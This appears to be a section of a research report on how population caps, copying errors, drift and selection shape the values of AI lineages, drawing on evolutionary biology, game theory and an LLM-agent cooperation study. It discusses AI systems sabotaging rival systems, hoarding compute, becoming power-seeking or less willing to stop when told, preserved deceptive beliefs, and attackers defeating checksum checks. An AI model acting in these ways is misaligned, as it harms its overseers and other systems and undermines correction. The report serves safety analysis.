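Muller's ratchet applies only when a lost type cannot be brought back, but with software it usually can be. Engineers can store the original weights as a *reference copy*, compare later copies with it and restore it if something has gone wrong. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that digital error correction could let advanced AI systems preserve detailed values for extremely long periods, far longer than human institutions have managed.

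A *checksum* is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a number 256 binary digits long, and changing even one digit of the file gives an unrelated result. A random error would leave the checksum unchanged only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. The company recalculates the checksum after every copy and discards any copy that doesn't match. Every detectable copying error is then equivalent to a lethal mutation, which can be removed as easily from a population of one as from a population of a million.

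Storing several reference copies protects the original. If each of ten stored copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage every year, and the company replaces damaged copies once a year, the chance that all ten are damaged in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Real failures are less independent, because a fire, a software fault or an attacker can damage many copies at once, so keeping copies in different places matters more than adding copies in the same place.

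These measures can keep accidental copying errors from accumulating under even the tightest cap, though a cap that counted stored files as copies could make this harder. A stored file does not compete or reproduce until somebody runs it, so a regulator could exempt inactive reference copies without enlarging the evolving population, as long as it controls who can restore them.

Restoration also works against changes that spread through selection or drift among running systems. Reinstalling the reference copy after a hundred generations removes all the defects from the earlier example at once. Experiments on models trained on model output point the same way, since restarting each cycle from the original model mostly stopped unwanted traits from growing. (Fresh real data can restore lost variety in a similar way.)

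### Where restoration fails

A system that must keep learning cannot match its original checksum, because training is meant to change the weights. A mismatch shows only that the weights have changed, not whether the change was good. The company therefore has to compare behaviour, and behavioural tests are noisy. If two systems each answer 1,000 questions and are honest about 95 per cent of the time, chance alone will typically make their scores differ by about one percentage point. The company could not reliably detect a decline of less than about two points.

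Comparing each successor only with its parent can miss a slow decline. If honesty falls by half a point per generation, each successor looks much like its parent and passes, but after twenty generations honesty has fallen by ten points. Comparing each successor with the reference copy would usually reveal the decline after four or five generations. But restoring the reference copy would also erase anything useful the system had learned since that copy was made. And if the training caused the decline through a mutation bias, repeating it will make the restored system decline again.

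Exact copying also preserves any flaw in the original. A company that chooses the highest-scoring model as its reference copy could preserve a deceptive belief of the kind Eicher simulated, and each restoration would undo any later change that happened to correct it. Keeping reference copies from several stages of development would give the company other versions to restore if it discovered the flaw. This would not help if every stage had the same flaw, or if nobody could tell which stage was best.

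Checking can also fail. An attacker who can replace both the reference copy and the recorded checksum can make an altered system pass. AI checkers descended from the systems they check may share their defects. The company can reduce both risks by keeping the original checksum with a separate organisation and using a checker from another lineage, though two lineages trained on similar data may still miss the same defects.

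Neglect may be a more common danger than attack. A check that almost never finds an error looks like a waste of money, and a company may drop it without any immediate loss. Bacteria sometimes lose copying accuracy in a similar way. Lafond and colleagues describe a laboratory population of *E. coli* in which a mutation that raised the mutation rate 150-fold became established after about 25,000 generations. Within another 10,000 generations, two further mutations had each halved the rate. If their effects multiplied, bacteria with both still mutated about 37 times as fast as their ancestors. A company that stopped checking copies could resume at any time, but it would need an undamaged reference copy to repair the errors that had accumulated.

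## Rivalry and cooperation in small populations

In most of the calculations so far, a variant's advantage did not depend on population size, and the question was whether chance would outweigh it. But when a company ranks its systems against one another, a system can improve its rank by making the others do worse. Such sabotage gives a greater advantage when there are few others. A cap can therefore change which traits selection favours as well as how strongly it favours them.

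### When harming a rival pays

Suppose a company runs N systems and copies each in proportion to the number of tasks it finishes. One system corrupts the files of a rival picked at random, which costs the saboteur c tasks and the rival d tasks. The other N − 1 systems lose an average of d/(N − 1) tasks each, so the saboteur gains on them if

d/(N − 1) > c

Suppose each saboteur loses one task (c = 1) and makes the other systems lose six in total (d = 6). In a population of five with one saboteur, the other four lose 1.5 tasks each on average, so the saboteur ends up 0.5 tasks ahead of them. In a population of a hundred, the others lose only about 0.06 each, and the saboteur ends up 0.94 behind. The break-even point is seven systems. A saboteur's average lead over the peaceful systems stays the same if others take up sabotage, because it never attacks itself and so faces one fewer attacker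 than they do. If all five systems sabotage, none has a lead on average, and each finishes seven fewer tasks.

The condition follows from an argument the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1970. He had already shown that altruism can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's relatedness to the actor, exceeds the actor's loss. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) recount in *Spite* that he at first thought selection could never favour harming another at no benefit to oneself, but changed his mind after discussions with George Price. Such harm can spread if relatedness is negative, meaning that the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to share the actor's genes.

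In a small population, an actor has negative relatedness to everyone else. Relatedness is measured relative to the population average, so an actor's relatedness to the whole population, itself included, averages zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the N − 1 others must add up to −1, or −1/(N − 1) each. By Hamilton's rule, selection therefore favors a spiteful act that lowers the actor's fitness by c and the recipient's by d if d/(N − 1) exceeds c. Hamilton nevertheless expected spite to matter little in nature, because it requires ways of doing harm with very little loss to the actor.

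Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, accept the condition but object to calling the behaviour spite. Harming others at random reduces the competition the actor faces, and in a population of N the actor receives about 1/N of that benefit. They therefore call the behaviour selfish, and reserve "spite" for harm aimed at less related individuals. Their example is an animal that takes more territory than it needs. In their model, selection favours a territory size of 1/(aN), where a is the loss in offspring from each extra unit of territory, so halving the population doubles that size. The choice of name does not affect which behaviour spreads, but their account implies that an AI system could sabotage its rivals or hoard computing time without anything resembling malice.

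### Hawks, doves and countries

In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) reached a similar result for games. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once everybody uses it. Schaffer found that in a finite population such a strategy raises the player's own payoff and also lowers competitors' payoffs, and that it lowers them more in smaller populations. In *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, Neill (2004) explains that this happens because a lone newcomer cannot play against itself, so it meets a different mix of opponents from everyone else.

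In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth V. Two doves share it, a dove gives way to a hawk, and two hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its payoff by C. In a very large population, the stable strategy is to play hawk with probability V/C. Schaffer's condition for a finite population of N animals multiplies this probability by N/(N − 2). If V is half of C, animals play hawk half the time in a very large population, 62.5 per cent of the time in a population of ten, and always in a population of four.

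*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. These players reject some peaceful divisions of a resource that players concerned only with their own payoff would accept. A handful of AI developers, each comparing itself with the others, might have similar incentives.

Simulations of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, also link larger populations to less spite. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite was less common in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20 when selection was strong. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) reports that larger populations weaken both selfishness and spite and help altruism in both the Moran and Wright-Fisher models.

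### Sabotage has to outweigh drift too

Neill's and Schaffer's calculations leave out drift, which is strongest in the small populations where sabotage is advantageous. Suppose each of the five systems would normally finish 30 tasks. A lead of 0.5 tasks is then an advantage of about 2 per cent, for which the crossover population is about fifty. In the Moran model, a lone saboteur's disposition takes over 20.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a neutral variant. Selection favours sabotage slightly, but whether it spreads depends almost entirely on chance.

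A newcomer that harms only one rival per generation cannot gain much more than this kind of borderline advantage. Even if sabotage wipes out the victim's entire output without reducing the newcomer's own, the newcomer's advantage is 1/(N − 2), where N is the population size. In any population of ten or more, N times this advantage is close to the crossover value of 1.

A saboteur does better by attacking all four rivals. If it gives up one task to attack each of them, it finishes 26 tasks and they finish 24 each. Its disposition then has a 25 per cent chance of taking over. When all five systems behave this way, each finishes two tasks instead of 30. A peaceful newcomer would finish six tasks while the saboteurs finished eight each, so selection would still work against it, and its chance of taking over would be only about 13 per cent. A company that looked only at its systems' rankings would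 not notice that their total output had collapsed.

Saboteurs that recognise and spare their own kind gain more as they become more common. Foster and colleagues describe fire ants in which workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it. Hamilton showed that such harm benefits those who commit it once their share of the population exceeds c/(c + d), which is one seventh when c is 1 and d is 6. That takes two saboteurs in a population of ten but fifteen in a population of a hundred, and a lone newcomer could multiply to fifteen only by luck. Copies of the same AI model might be able to recognise one another fairly easily.

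Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. A population cap would weaken many of the advantages he expects such systems to have, but these results suggest that it could also give them a new advantage, though usually a small one.

### Reciprocity and the one-third law

Small populations can also help cooperation get started. Suppose pairs of players meet for ten rounds and choose in each round whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the other gets 5. A *defector* never cooperates. A *reciprocator* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two reciprocators earn 30 points each and two defectors earn 10 each, while in a mixed pair the reciprocator earns 9 and the defector 14.

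Rare reciprocators in a very large population nearly always meet defectors, so they earn 9 when most others earn 10, and selection eliminates them. They do better than defectors only once they exceed one seventeenth of the population. In a finite population, they can pass this threshold by chance. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) proved in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that a single reciprocator is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer if the threshold is below one third.

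This *one-third law* assumes a large population of constant size in which anyone can meet anyone, and a game with only a small effect on reproduction. Each strategy must also be the best reply to itself. The law therefore doesn't apply to cooperation in a single-round game, where defecting is the best reply whatever the other player does.

For smaller populations, Nowak and colleagues give an exact condition, still assuming weak selection. With the payoffs above, it sets the minimum number of rounds that players must play together for selection to favour a lone reciprocator. The table compares this minimum with the effects on rivalry, using the same costs and prizes as before.

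| Population size | Lead from harming one rival | How often the stable strategy plays hawk | Rounds needed to favour reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 tasks | Always | More than 10.5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 83 per cent | More than 5.5 |
| 10 | −0.33 | 62.5 per cent | More than 3.9 |
| 100 | −0.94 | 51 per cent | More than 3.1 |

Reciprocators have their best chance, relative to a neutral newcomer, in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a partner also helps a competitor. In very large ones, selection reliably removes reciprocators before they become common enough to benefit from one another.

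Selection may help reciprocators only slightly, even in a population of ten. If fitness is 0.99 plus a hundredth of a player's average score, a lone reciprocator among ten has an 11.4 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral newcomer. A cap of ten would allow reciprocity to become established among AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly, but it would still die out in most cases.

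Under the same theory, population size can change which of two strategies is stable. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which one strategy earns more than the other against every opponent. Only the higher-earning strategy is stable in populations of 22 or more, while only the lower-earning one is stable in populations of 17 or fewer.

### Cooperators that enlarge the population

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, found another way for chance to favour cooperation. In their model, cooperators produce something that everybody can use, as some yeast cells release an enzyme that turns a complex sugar into food. Cheats use it without producing any and reproduce slightly faster, so they always win in an infinite population. But a population of cooperators can grow larger than a population of cheats.

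Suppose an environment supports an average of 20 cooperators or 10 cheats, and cooperating puts an individual at no disadvantage. A lone cooperator that arrives among 10 cheats takes over with probability 1/10, while a lone cheat that arrives among 20 cooperators takes over with probability 1/20. Cooperators therefore replace cheats more easily than the reverse, because a lone cheat has more individuals to displace.

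The benefit can outweigh a cost, provided the populations are small. If N₁ is the number of cooperators the environment supports and N₂ the number of cheats, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive amounts to

cost of cooperating < ln(N₁/N₂) / N₂

where the cost is the proportional reduction in the birth rate. With 20 cooperators or 10 cheats, cooperators can afford a cost of about 7 per cent. With 2,000 or 1,000, they can afford only 0.07 per cent. (The derivation assumes fairly large populations, so the figure for the smaller one is rough.) Dividing a large population into small patches with little movement between them doubles the affordable cost, because patches full of cooperators also send out more migrants.

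In a yeast experiment that Constable and colleagues discuss, cheats that began as 1 per cent of the cells on a plate declined and became undetectable after about 800 generations. This fits their model, but it is not strong evidence for this mechanism, because cooperators that grow in clusters can also keep the benefits of cooperation to themselves. The cooperators' advantage depends on a lone newcomer arriving in a settled population. If cooperators and cheats start in equal numbers, the faster-breeding cheats are more likely to win.

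A hard cap may remove this advantage. If a company always fills ten slots, whether its systems cooperate or cheat, then N₁ and N₂ are both 10. The logarithm of their ratio is then zero, so the effect cannot offset any reproductive disadvantage of cooperating. This is an inference from the formula, since Constable and colleagues did not model copy caps, though they point out that standard models with a fixed population size miss the effect.

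The inference does not apply to every cap. Suppose each system has to earn enough to pay for its own computing, and without a cap, a company could support 20 cooperative systems or five uncooperative ones. A cap of ten would still leave the cooperative population twice as large as the uncooperative one, while a cap of five would make them equal. Cooperation keeps its advantage as long as it can still increase the number of systems, so a tax on each copy might preserve the advantage where a fixed quota would remove it.

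Related models also depend on a population size that can change. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) finds that random variation in population size can favour cooperation even when individuals mix freely and meet only once. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes a temporary version of the effect. When many small groups start growing, those that happen to contain more cooperators grow larger, which raises the cooperators' share across all the groups. As the groups fill up, selection for cheats becomes stronger than this effect.

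### Hundreds of agents in groups of four or 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation among many more agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three small language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies for three games. They requested a "collective" attitude in half of the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and a "selfish" one in the other half. The model then turned each strategy into a short program, which let the researchers simulate hundreds of agents with little compute.

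In the *public goods* game, the experimenters double every contribution and share it equally among the group. In the *collective risk* game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that can run out. Each game lasts 20 rounds.

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they play in random groups of either four or 64. Each user then looks at one random peer and is more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer scored higher. Users also switch model or attitude at random, with a probability of 0.25 per cent for each. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent for the lowest total score possible and 100 per cent for the highest.

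| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 per cent | 11 per cent | 65 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Collective risk | 18 per cent | 9 per cent | 57 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Common pool | 56 per cent | 19 per cent | 91 per cent | 15 per cent |

Small groups probably help for more than one reason. Willis and colleagues think they help because some happen to consist entirely of collective agents and do very well. But the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should average out much of this luck. Group size also changes incentives. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has four members, but only 3 per cent when it has 64.

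The attitude in the prompt also predicts behaviour imperfectly. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection cut the collective share to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. Most users had switched to Gemini's "selfish" strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups.

### Group size and population size

The population was 512 in every run, so the experiment shows the effect of group size, not of a population cap. Group size affects whom an agent plays with, while population size affects whom it competes with for successors, and the N in the condition for sabotage is the number of those competitors. Harming a groupmate in this simulation barely improves an agent's standing among 512 users, even in a group of four.

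The difference matters because a free-rider in these games always finishes a round ahead of the contributors in its own group. In the public goods game, it leads by exactly one point, whatever the others do. With 128 groups, a collective agent in a successful group can outscore a selfish agent in a failing one, and users may then copy the collective agent. If the whole population were a single group of four, a contributor could never outscore a consistent free-rider. Splitting many agents into small teams might therefore support cooperation, while a cap that left only one small team might undermine it.

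However, drift would be much stronger in such a small population. Under the standard settings, when a peer leads by a tenth of the scoring range, the effect is roughly that of a 10 per cent advantage. That is easily enough for selection to outweigh drift among 512 users but only borderline among ten. Willis and colleagues did not test smaller populations, but they did reduce the strength of selection to a quarter, which should similarly strengthen drift relative to selection. With weaker selection, the collective share in groups of 64 rose from 11 to 23 per cent in the public goods game, from 9 to 24 in the collective risk game and from 19 to 36 in the common pool game.

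Without selection, the share of collective agents would average 50 per cent, but in a population of ten it would vary widely between runs. At the same mutation rate, a user would switch model or attitude at random only about once every 20 generations, so most populations would consist almost entirely of either collective or selfish agents.

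## Whether drift is safer than selection

A tight cap can leave more of an AI lineage's future to chance. That is an improvement only if selection would do more harm than random changes, and people who study cultural evolution and human values disagree about which is worse.

### The case for drift

Suppose companies copy power-seeking systems 1 per cent more often than others, perhaps because such systems secure more computing time and finish more work. Suppose also that new variants are as likely to weaken power-seeking as to strengthen it. In a population of a thousand, practically every variant that takes over makes the systems more power-seeking. In a population of ten, about 55 per cent do, and the rest make them less so. By Kimura's formula, cutting the population from a thousand to ten slows the average movement towards power-seeking about 110-fold.

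Yeast experiments show that selection is weaker in smaller populations. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) analysed 768 populations that had evolved for 500 generations. Their conditions differed only in bottleneck size, the number of cells carried over at each transfer to fresh medium. All the populations with bottlenecks of about 10,000 or 20,000 cells had measurably adapted, as had most of those with 5,000, but only about 34 per cent of those with 1,000 had.

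Drift is appealing because it has no preferred direction, whereas selection may favor harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich describe natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and note that altruism evolves only under specific conditions. They therefore find it plausible that intelligent aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance. A drifting lineage could also acquire those vices, but it would be just as likely to lose them.

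This argument depends on selection favouring harmful traits. If customers and regulators mostly reward obedience, as dog breeders reward gentleness, a cap weakens useful selection. The harmful trait's advantage must also be small enough for drift to outweigh it in a capped population.

### Hanson's case against drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human civilisation already suffers from too little selection. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving, where a car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the driver's errors all stay within limits. He argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease tested them often, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it.

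Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single dominant elite culture. Peace and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die, while admired activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson thinks the norms that everybody has to share are drifting into maladaptation. He exempts technology and business practices, which individuals can vary on their own and which still improve quickly. He points above all to falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and halt innovation. Insular groups such as the Amish, which double in number every twenty years, would eventually take over.

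In this report's terms, Hanson's population consists of cultures, so billions of people who share one culture have an N of about one, like a million instances of the same model. A strict cap on distinct AI versions would, by design, create the conditions he fears, which are few variants, weak selection and rapid change.

Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do. He includes both random walks away from useful norms and predictable slides back towards natural human tendencies, such as laziness, selfishness and a focus on the present, once selection stops holding these tendencies in check. A geneticist would call the second kind a mutation bias. AI systems might similarly slide back towards whatever their training makes easiest.

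In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether AIs or brain emulations would escape the problem. He expects selection among them to be much stronger, because people could make new digital minds faster than the economy grows, which would push wages down to subsistence and let poverty eliminate the less adaptive ones. Variety could fall because easy communication favours a single culture, or rise because different groups might manage the transition to digital minds differently. He sees no reason why digital minds' natural rate of internal drift would differ much from ours. However, if people control digital minds tightly for fear of misalignment, those minds could not form their own cultures, and both they and humanity would keep drifting. He calls this a neglected downside of AI safety efforts.

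Bostrom wanted limits on reproduction partly to prevent subsistence wages, but Hanson regards such wages as a source of discipline. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson writes that people who want strong limits on all reproduction "seem committed to cultural drift no matter the cost". He is a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people who dislike markets running human life seem readier to let markets run the world of AIs. He thinks people might still prevent this if they love AIs enough to shield them from capitalism, or fear them enough to bind them by law to human culture.

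### Adaptive for whom

An adaptive culture, in Hanson's sense, is one that lasts. The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is then a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection has worked as it should. The harms Hanson mentions, such as the loss of innovation and liberal norms, are harms by the standards of the disappearing culture.

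*Considerations on Cultural Drift* is more sympathetic but describes a similar circularity. People want to preserve parts of their culture despite natural selection, and Hanson thinks this desire is part of what is killing their culture. The essay also questions his forecast about innovation, because research institutions and AI could make up for a shrinking population.

A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* separates several meanings of "adaptive". A culture may be good at spreading itself, or it may help its members have more children. An AI may be good at earning money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. These can conflict, and the commenter notes that modern capitalist cultures have low birth rates. None of them is the same as being morally good, since an AI system that profits by misleading customers is adaptive in the commercial sense until someone stops it.

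Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to be adaptive. This is a good argument that survival is necessary, but it does not show that whatever survives is worth having. A commenter on *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagines a future that belongs entirely to the descendants of an AI built to clean houses, where the houses are spotless but nobody lives in them.

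The argument from survival is also weaker for AI systems than for cultures, because people can keep running a system that would lose in open competition. A company could use a cautious model for years, provided the company stayed in business. The pressure to be adaptive then applies to the company or country that owns the system. A country that capped its AI systems while its rivals did not could still face Hanson's problem.

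### Why random changes might lose what matters

A lineage could survive indefinitely and still lose its good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless detailed human values shape it. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one ideal experience forever. Another mind enjoys the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

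LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares a mind that lacks only one value to a phone number with one wrong digit. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible change would be fatal, not that every change would be. Drift may still be fatal, because a random process that keeps altering values will eventually alter an essential one, and a system that has lost a value has no reason to restore it.

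*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is still worth only 0.034, because one low factor makes the whole product low.

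In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that slightly wrong AI values would be disastrous. She points out that the usual examples leave out an entire value, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. Machine learning errs differently: a system that has learned from many faces produces slightly wrong faces, and one that has learned human values might produce a slightly wrong but still wonderful future.

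Drift can cause both kinds of error. When values vary by degree, drift makes many small shifts, which are closer to Grace's slightly wrong face. But it can also completely remove a rare safety behaviour from a model's training sample, which is more like a missing nostril.

Grace's other reply is that small errors matter less if AI systems don't take over suddenly. People could then keep correcting the errors, and the outcome would depend on how fast values go wrong compared with how fast people can correct them. She notes that laws and social pressure already restrain many imperfectly aligned agents and processes, including corporations and political competition.

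Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a narrow target need not be hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers found them, and evolution produced wings despite the enormous number of possible genomes. This is a good answer to general pessimism, but it does not help the case for drift, because design and selection hit those targets by favouring flight, and drift does not favour any trait over another.

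### An illustrative model of the two dangers

A simple model shows how much the comparison depends on these arguments. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Describe a lineage's values by n numbers, one for its honesty, one for its willingness to stop when told to, and so on. In every round, selection moves one of them a distance v in a harmful direction. Drift also moves each number at random, with variance D. After t rounds,

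expected squared distance from the starting values = v²t² + nDt

Selection's term grows with t² and drift's only with t, so selection accumulates faster. Let v = 0.01, D = 0.0001 and n = 100.

| Round | Contribution of selection | Contribution of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Drift contributes more until round 100, which is more than eight years away if a round lasts a month. After that, selection contributes more, and the gap keeps growing.

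But drift spreads its effect over a hundred dimensions. After 100 rounds, selection has moved the lineage by one unit in the dimension it pushes, while drift has typically moved it by 0.1 in either direction there. In that dimension, selection matches drift after a single round. Someone who fears only power-seeking should therefore prefer drift almost from the start, but for anyone who accepts that values are fragile and thinks the other 99 dimensions matter just as much, drift is the greater danger for the first hundred rounds.

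The model also assumes that the starting values are ideal, which they probably are not. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that a society which preserved typical early 21st-century values might miss a great deal of moral progress. Drift is a poor way to improve imperfect values. If the best values lie one unit from the starting ones, a single round of drift brings the lineage closer to them about 31 per cent of the time. A hundred rounds almost never do, because in a hundred dimensions nearly every long random walk leads away from any particular point.

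Grace's corrections change the long-run result. If people move every value 5 per cent of the way back to where it started in each round, the expected squared distance levels off at about 0.14, with 0.04 from selection and 0.10 from drift. If they correct only 1 per cent per round, it levels off at about 1.5, of which selection contributes 1.0. Drift is therefore the larger problem unless correction is weak. Selection may also be easier to correct, since people who know which dimension it acts on have to watch only that one, while for drift they have to watch all hundred.

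### What a cap does to v and D

A cap can reduce v, increase D, do both or do neither, depending on the source of new variants. If new variants arise rarely and have small advantages, as in the power-seeking example, cutting the population from a thousand to ten reduces v about a hundredfold. D hardly changes, because neutral variants replace one another at the same rate in populations of any size.

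In the earlier example, a company keeps the best fifth of its varied candidates. Cutting the number of candidates from 100 to ten has almost the opposite effect there, leaving v nearly the same but making D about ten times as large. The table compares total squared distances.

| Situation | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No tight cap (v = 0.01, D = 0.0001) | 2 | 110 |
| Cap with rare, slightly favoured variants (v falls to 0.0001) | 1 | 10 |
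| Cap with selection among varied candidates (D rises to 0.001) | 11 | 200 |

In the second row, the cap halves the total by round 100 and cuts it by about nine tenths by round 1,000. In the third row, the cap raises the total throughout. AI companies already test many candidates and keep the best, so the third row seems closer to current practice, at least for traits that affect test results.

Biased mutation adds a steady shift that a cap does not reduce. Restoring a reference copy resets t to zero. Halving the time between restorations halves the most that drift can contribute but cuts selection's contribution to a quarter, because selection's contribution grows with the square of time. A company that restores often therefore gains less from a cap that weakens selection.

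### Fifty small populations

So far the model has followed a single lineage, but the number of separate lineages matters too. Suppose fifty developers each keep a few versions and never copy one another, and chance gives each developer's population a 2 per cent risk of ending up dangerous. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

A single population would carry a 2 per cent risk. If one dangerous population is enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance by releasing systems that copy themselves across the internet, fifty independent populations would be much riskier than one.

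Selection would make the fifty outcomes less independent. If all the developers face the same customers and one harmful trait sells, their systems will tend to become dangerous together. In the extreme case, there is a 2 per cent chance that all fifty become dangerous and a 98 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of dangerous populations is one in both cases, but when a population becomes dangerous through drift, the others are usually still safe.

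If each of fifty populations independently has a 2 per cent risk of becoming dangerous, three or more will become dangerous about 8 per cent of the time, and four or more about 1.8 per cent. Fifty populations are therefore safer than one only if the sound populations can contain three dangerous ones at once.

Diversity also helps when people can recognise the best population and copy it. In Forethought's five-factor model, the average future is worth 0.03, but the best of fifty independent futures is typically worth about 0.25. Getting this benefit requires selection among populations, and the people choosing have to judge by value rather than sales.

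Hanson's peasant cultures had variety and selection, and he suggests that breaking the world into many insular groups could help restore them. He admits this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds that the children of groups that are not very insular would join the dominant culture. AI developers, who imitate one another within months, would be even harder to keep apart. The damage from a failed peasant culture was also mostly local, which may not be true of a powerful AI system.

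### Which is easier to notice

Comparing isolated developers can help distinguish selection from drift. Suppose ten developers start with identical systems, and a year later nine of them have systems that are less willing to stop when told to. Drift alone would move at least nine of the ten in the same direction only about 2 per cent of the time. Biologists use similar evidence. Feder and colleagues consider three yeast mutations probably beneficial, partly because mutations in the same genes arose and spread in several separate populations.

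However, agreement among developers does not prove that selection is responsible. Similar training data or copying between developers could also push all ten systems the same way. Selection may also be harder to notice. When drift scatters the systems, users can see that one behaves differently from its competitors. If selection moves all of them together, only a comparison with old versions would reveal the change.

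With a single population, researchers have to rely on its history. The *frequency increment test*, which Feder and colleagues proposed, checks whether a variant's share has changed more consistently than drift would predict. If the share goes from ν₀ to ν₁ over a period of Δt generations, the rescaled change is

Y = (ν₁ − ν₀) / √[2ν₀(1 − ν₀)Δt]

The denominator adjusts for drift moving a share further when the share is near 50 per cent or when more time passes. Under drift, the Y values vary around zero with a variance of one divided by the population size. Under selection, their average differs from zero. Researchers calculate t, the average divided by its standard error, and compare it with the threshold for a standard t-test. They do not need to know the population size, because they can estimate the strength of drift from the variation among the Y values.

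Suppose the share of AI versions that stall is 30, 38, 42, 55 and 60 per cent in five successive generations. The four values of Y are 0.12, 0.06, 0.19 and 0.07. Their average is 0.110 and the standard error is 0.029, so t is 3.8. The usual threshold for four values is 3.2, so the test rejects drift. With only the first three generations, t is 2.8 and the threshold is 12.7, so the test does not reject drift. Two generations give only one value of Y, which is too few for the test.

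### Too little data

The test works best when selection is neither very weak nor very strong. A weak advantage barely changes the variant's share during the observation period, while a strong one fixes the variant so quickly that few useful measurements can be taken. In simulated populations of 10,000, Feder and colleagues could detect selection reasonably often once population size multiplied by advantage exceeded about 10. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series Using Various Parametric Approximations* gives a similar threshold. In a population of ten, reaching that threshold would require an advantage of more than about 100 per cent, and such a variant would usually take over within a few generations. A tight cap therefore makes selection harder to detect.

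The test can also miss selection when samples are small. Feder and colleagues applied it to viruses grown at rising temperatures. Most of the mutations were probably beneficial, but only one gave a significant result, partly because each measurement came from ten viruses or fewer. An older test has the opposite fault, and in some simulations it rejected drift 50 times as often as it should have.

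Linguists have used the frequency increment test to study changes such as the spread of "snuck" in place of "sneaked". Newberry and colleagues applied it to 36 English verbs over 200 years and found evidence of selection in six. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with different ways of dividing the 200 years into periods. Each division gave between about three and seven verbs that seemed to be under selection, but not always the same ones. Only four verbs showed selection under most of the divisions. In more than a third of the analyses, the changes did not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. Anyone applying the test to AI releases would also have to choose how to group them, such as by month, quarter or year, and would have far less data.

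Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, tried to avoid these problems by training a neural network on simulated histories, some with selection and some without. The number of periods hardly affected its accuracy. But the simulations followed a thousand individuals for 200 generations under the Wright-Fisher model, so a network trained on them might do poorly on a few generations of AI systems whose designers borrow from one another.

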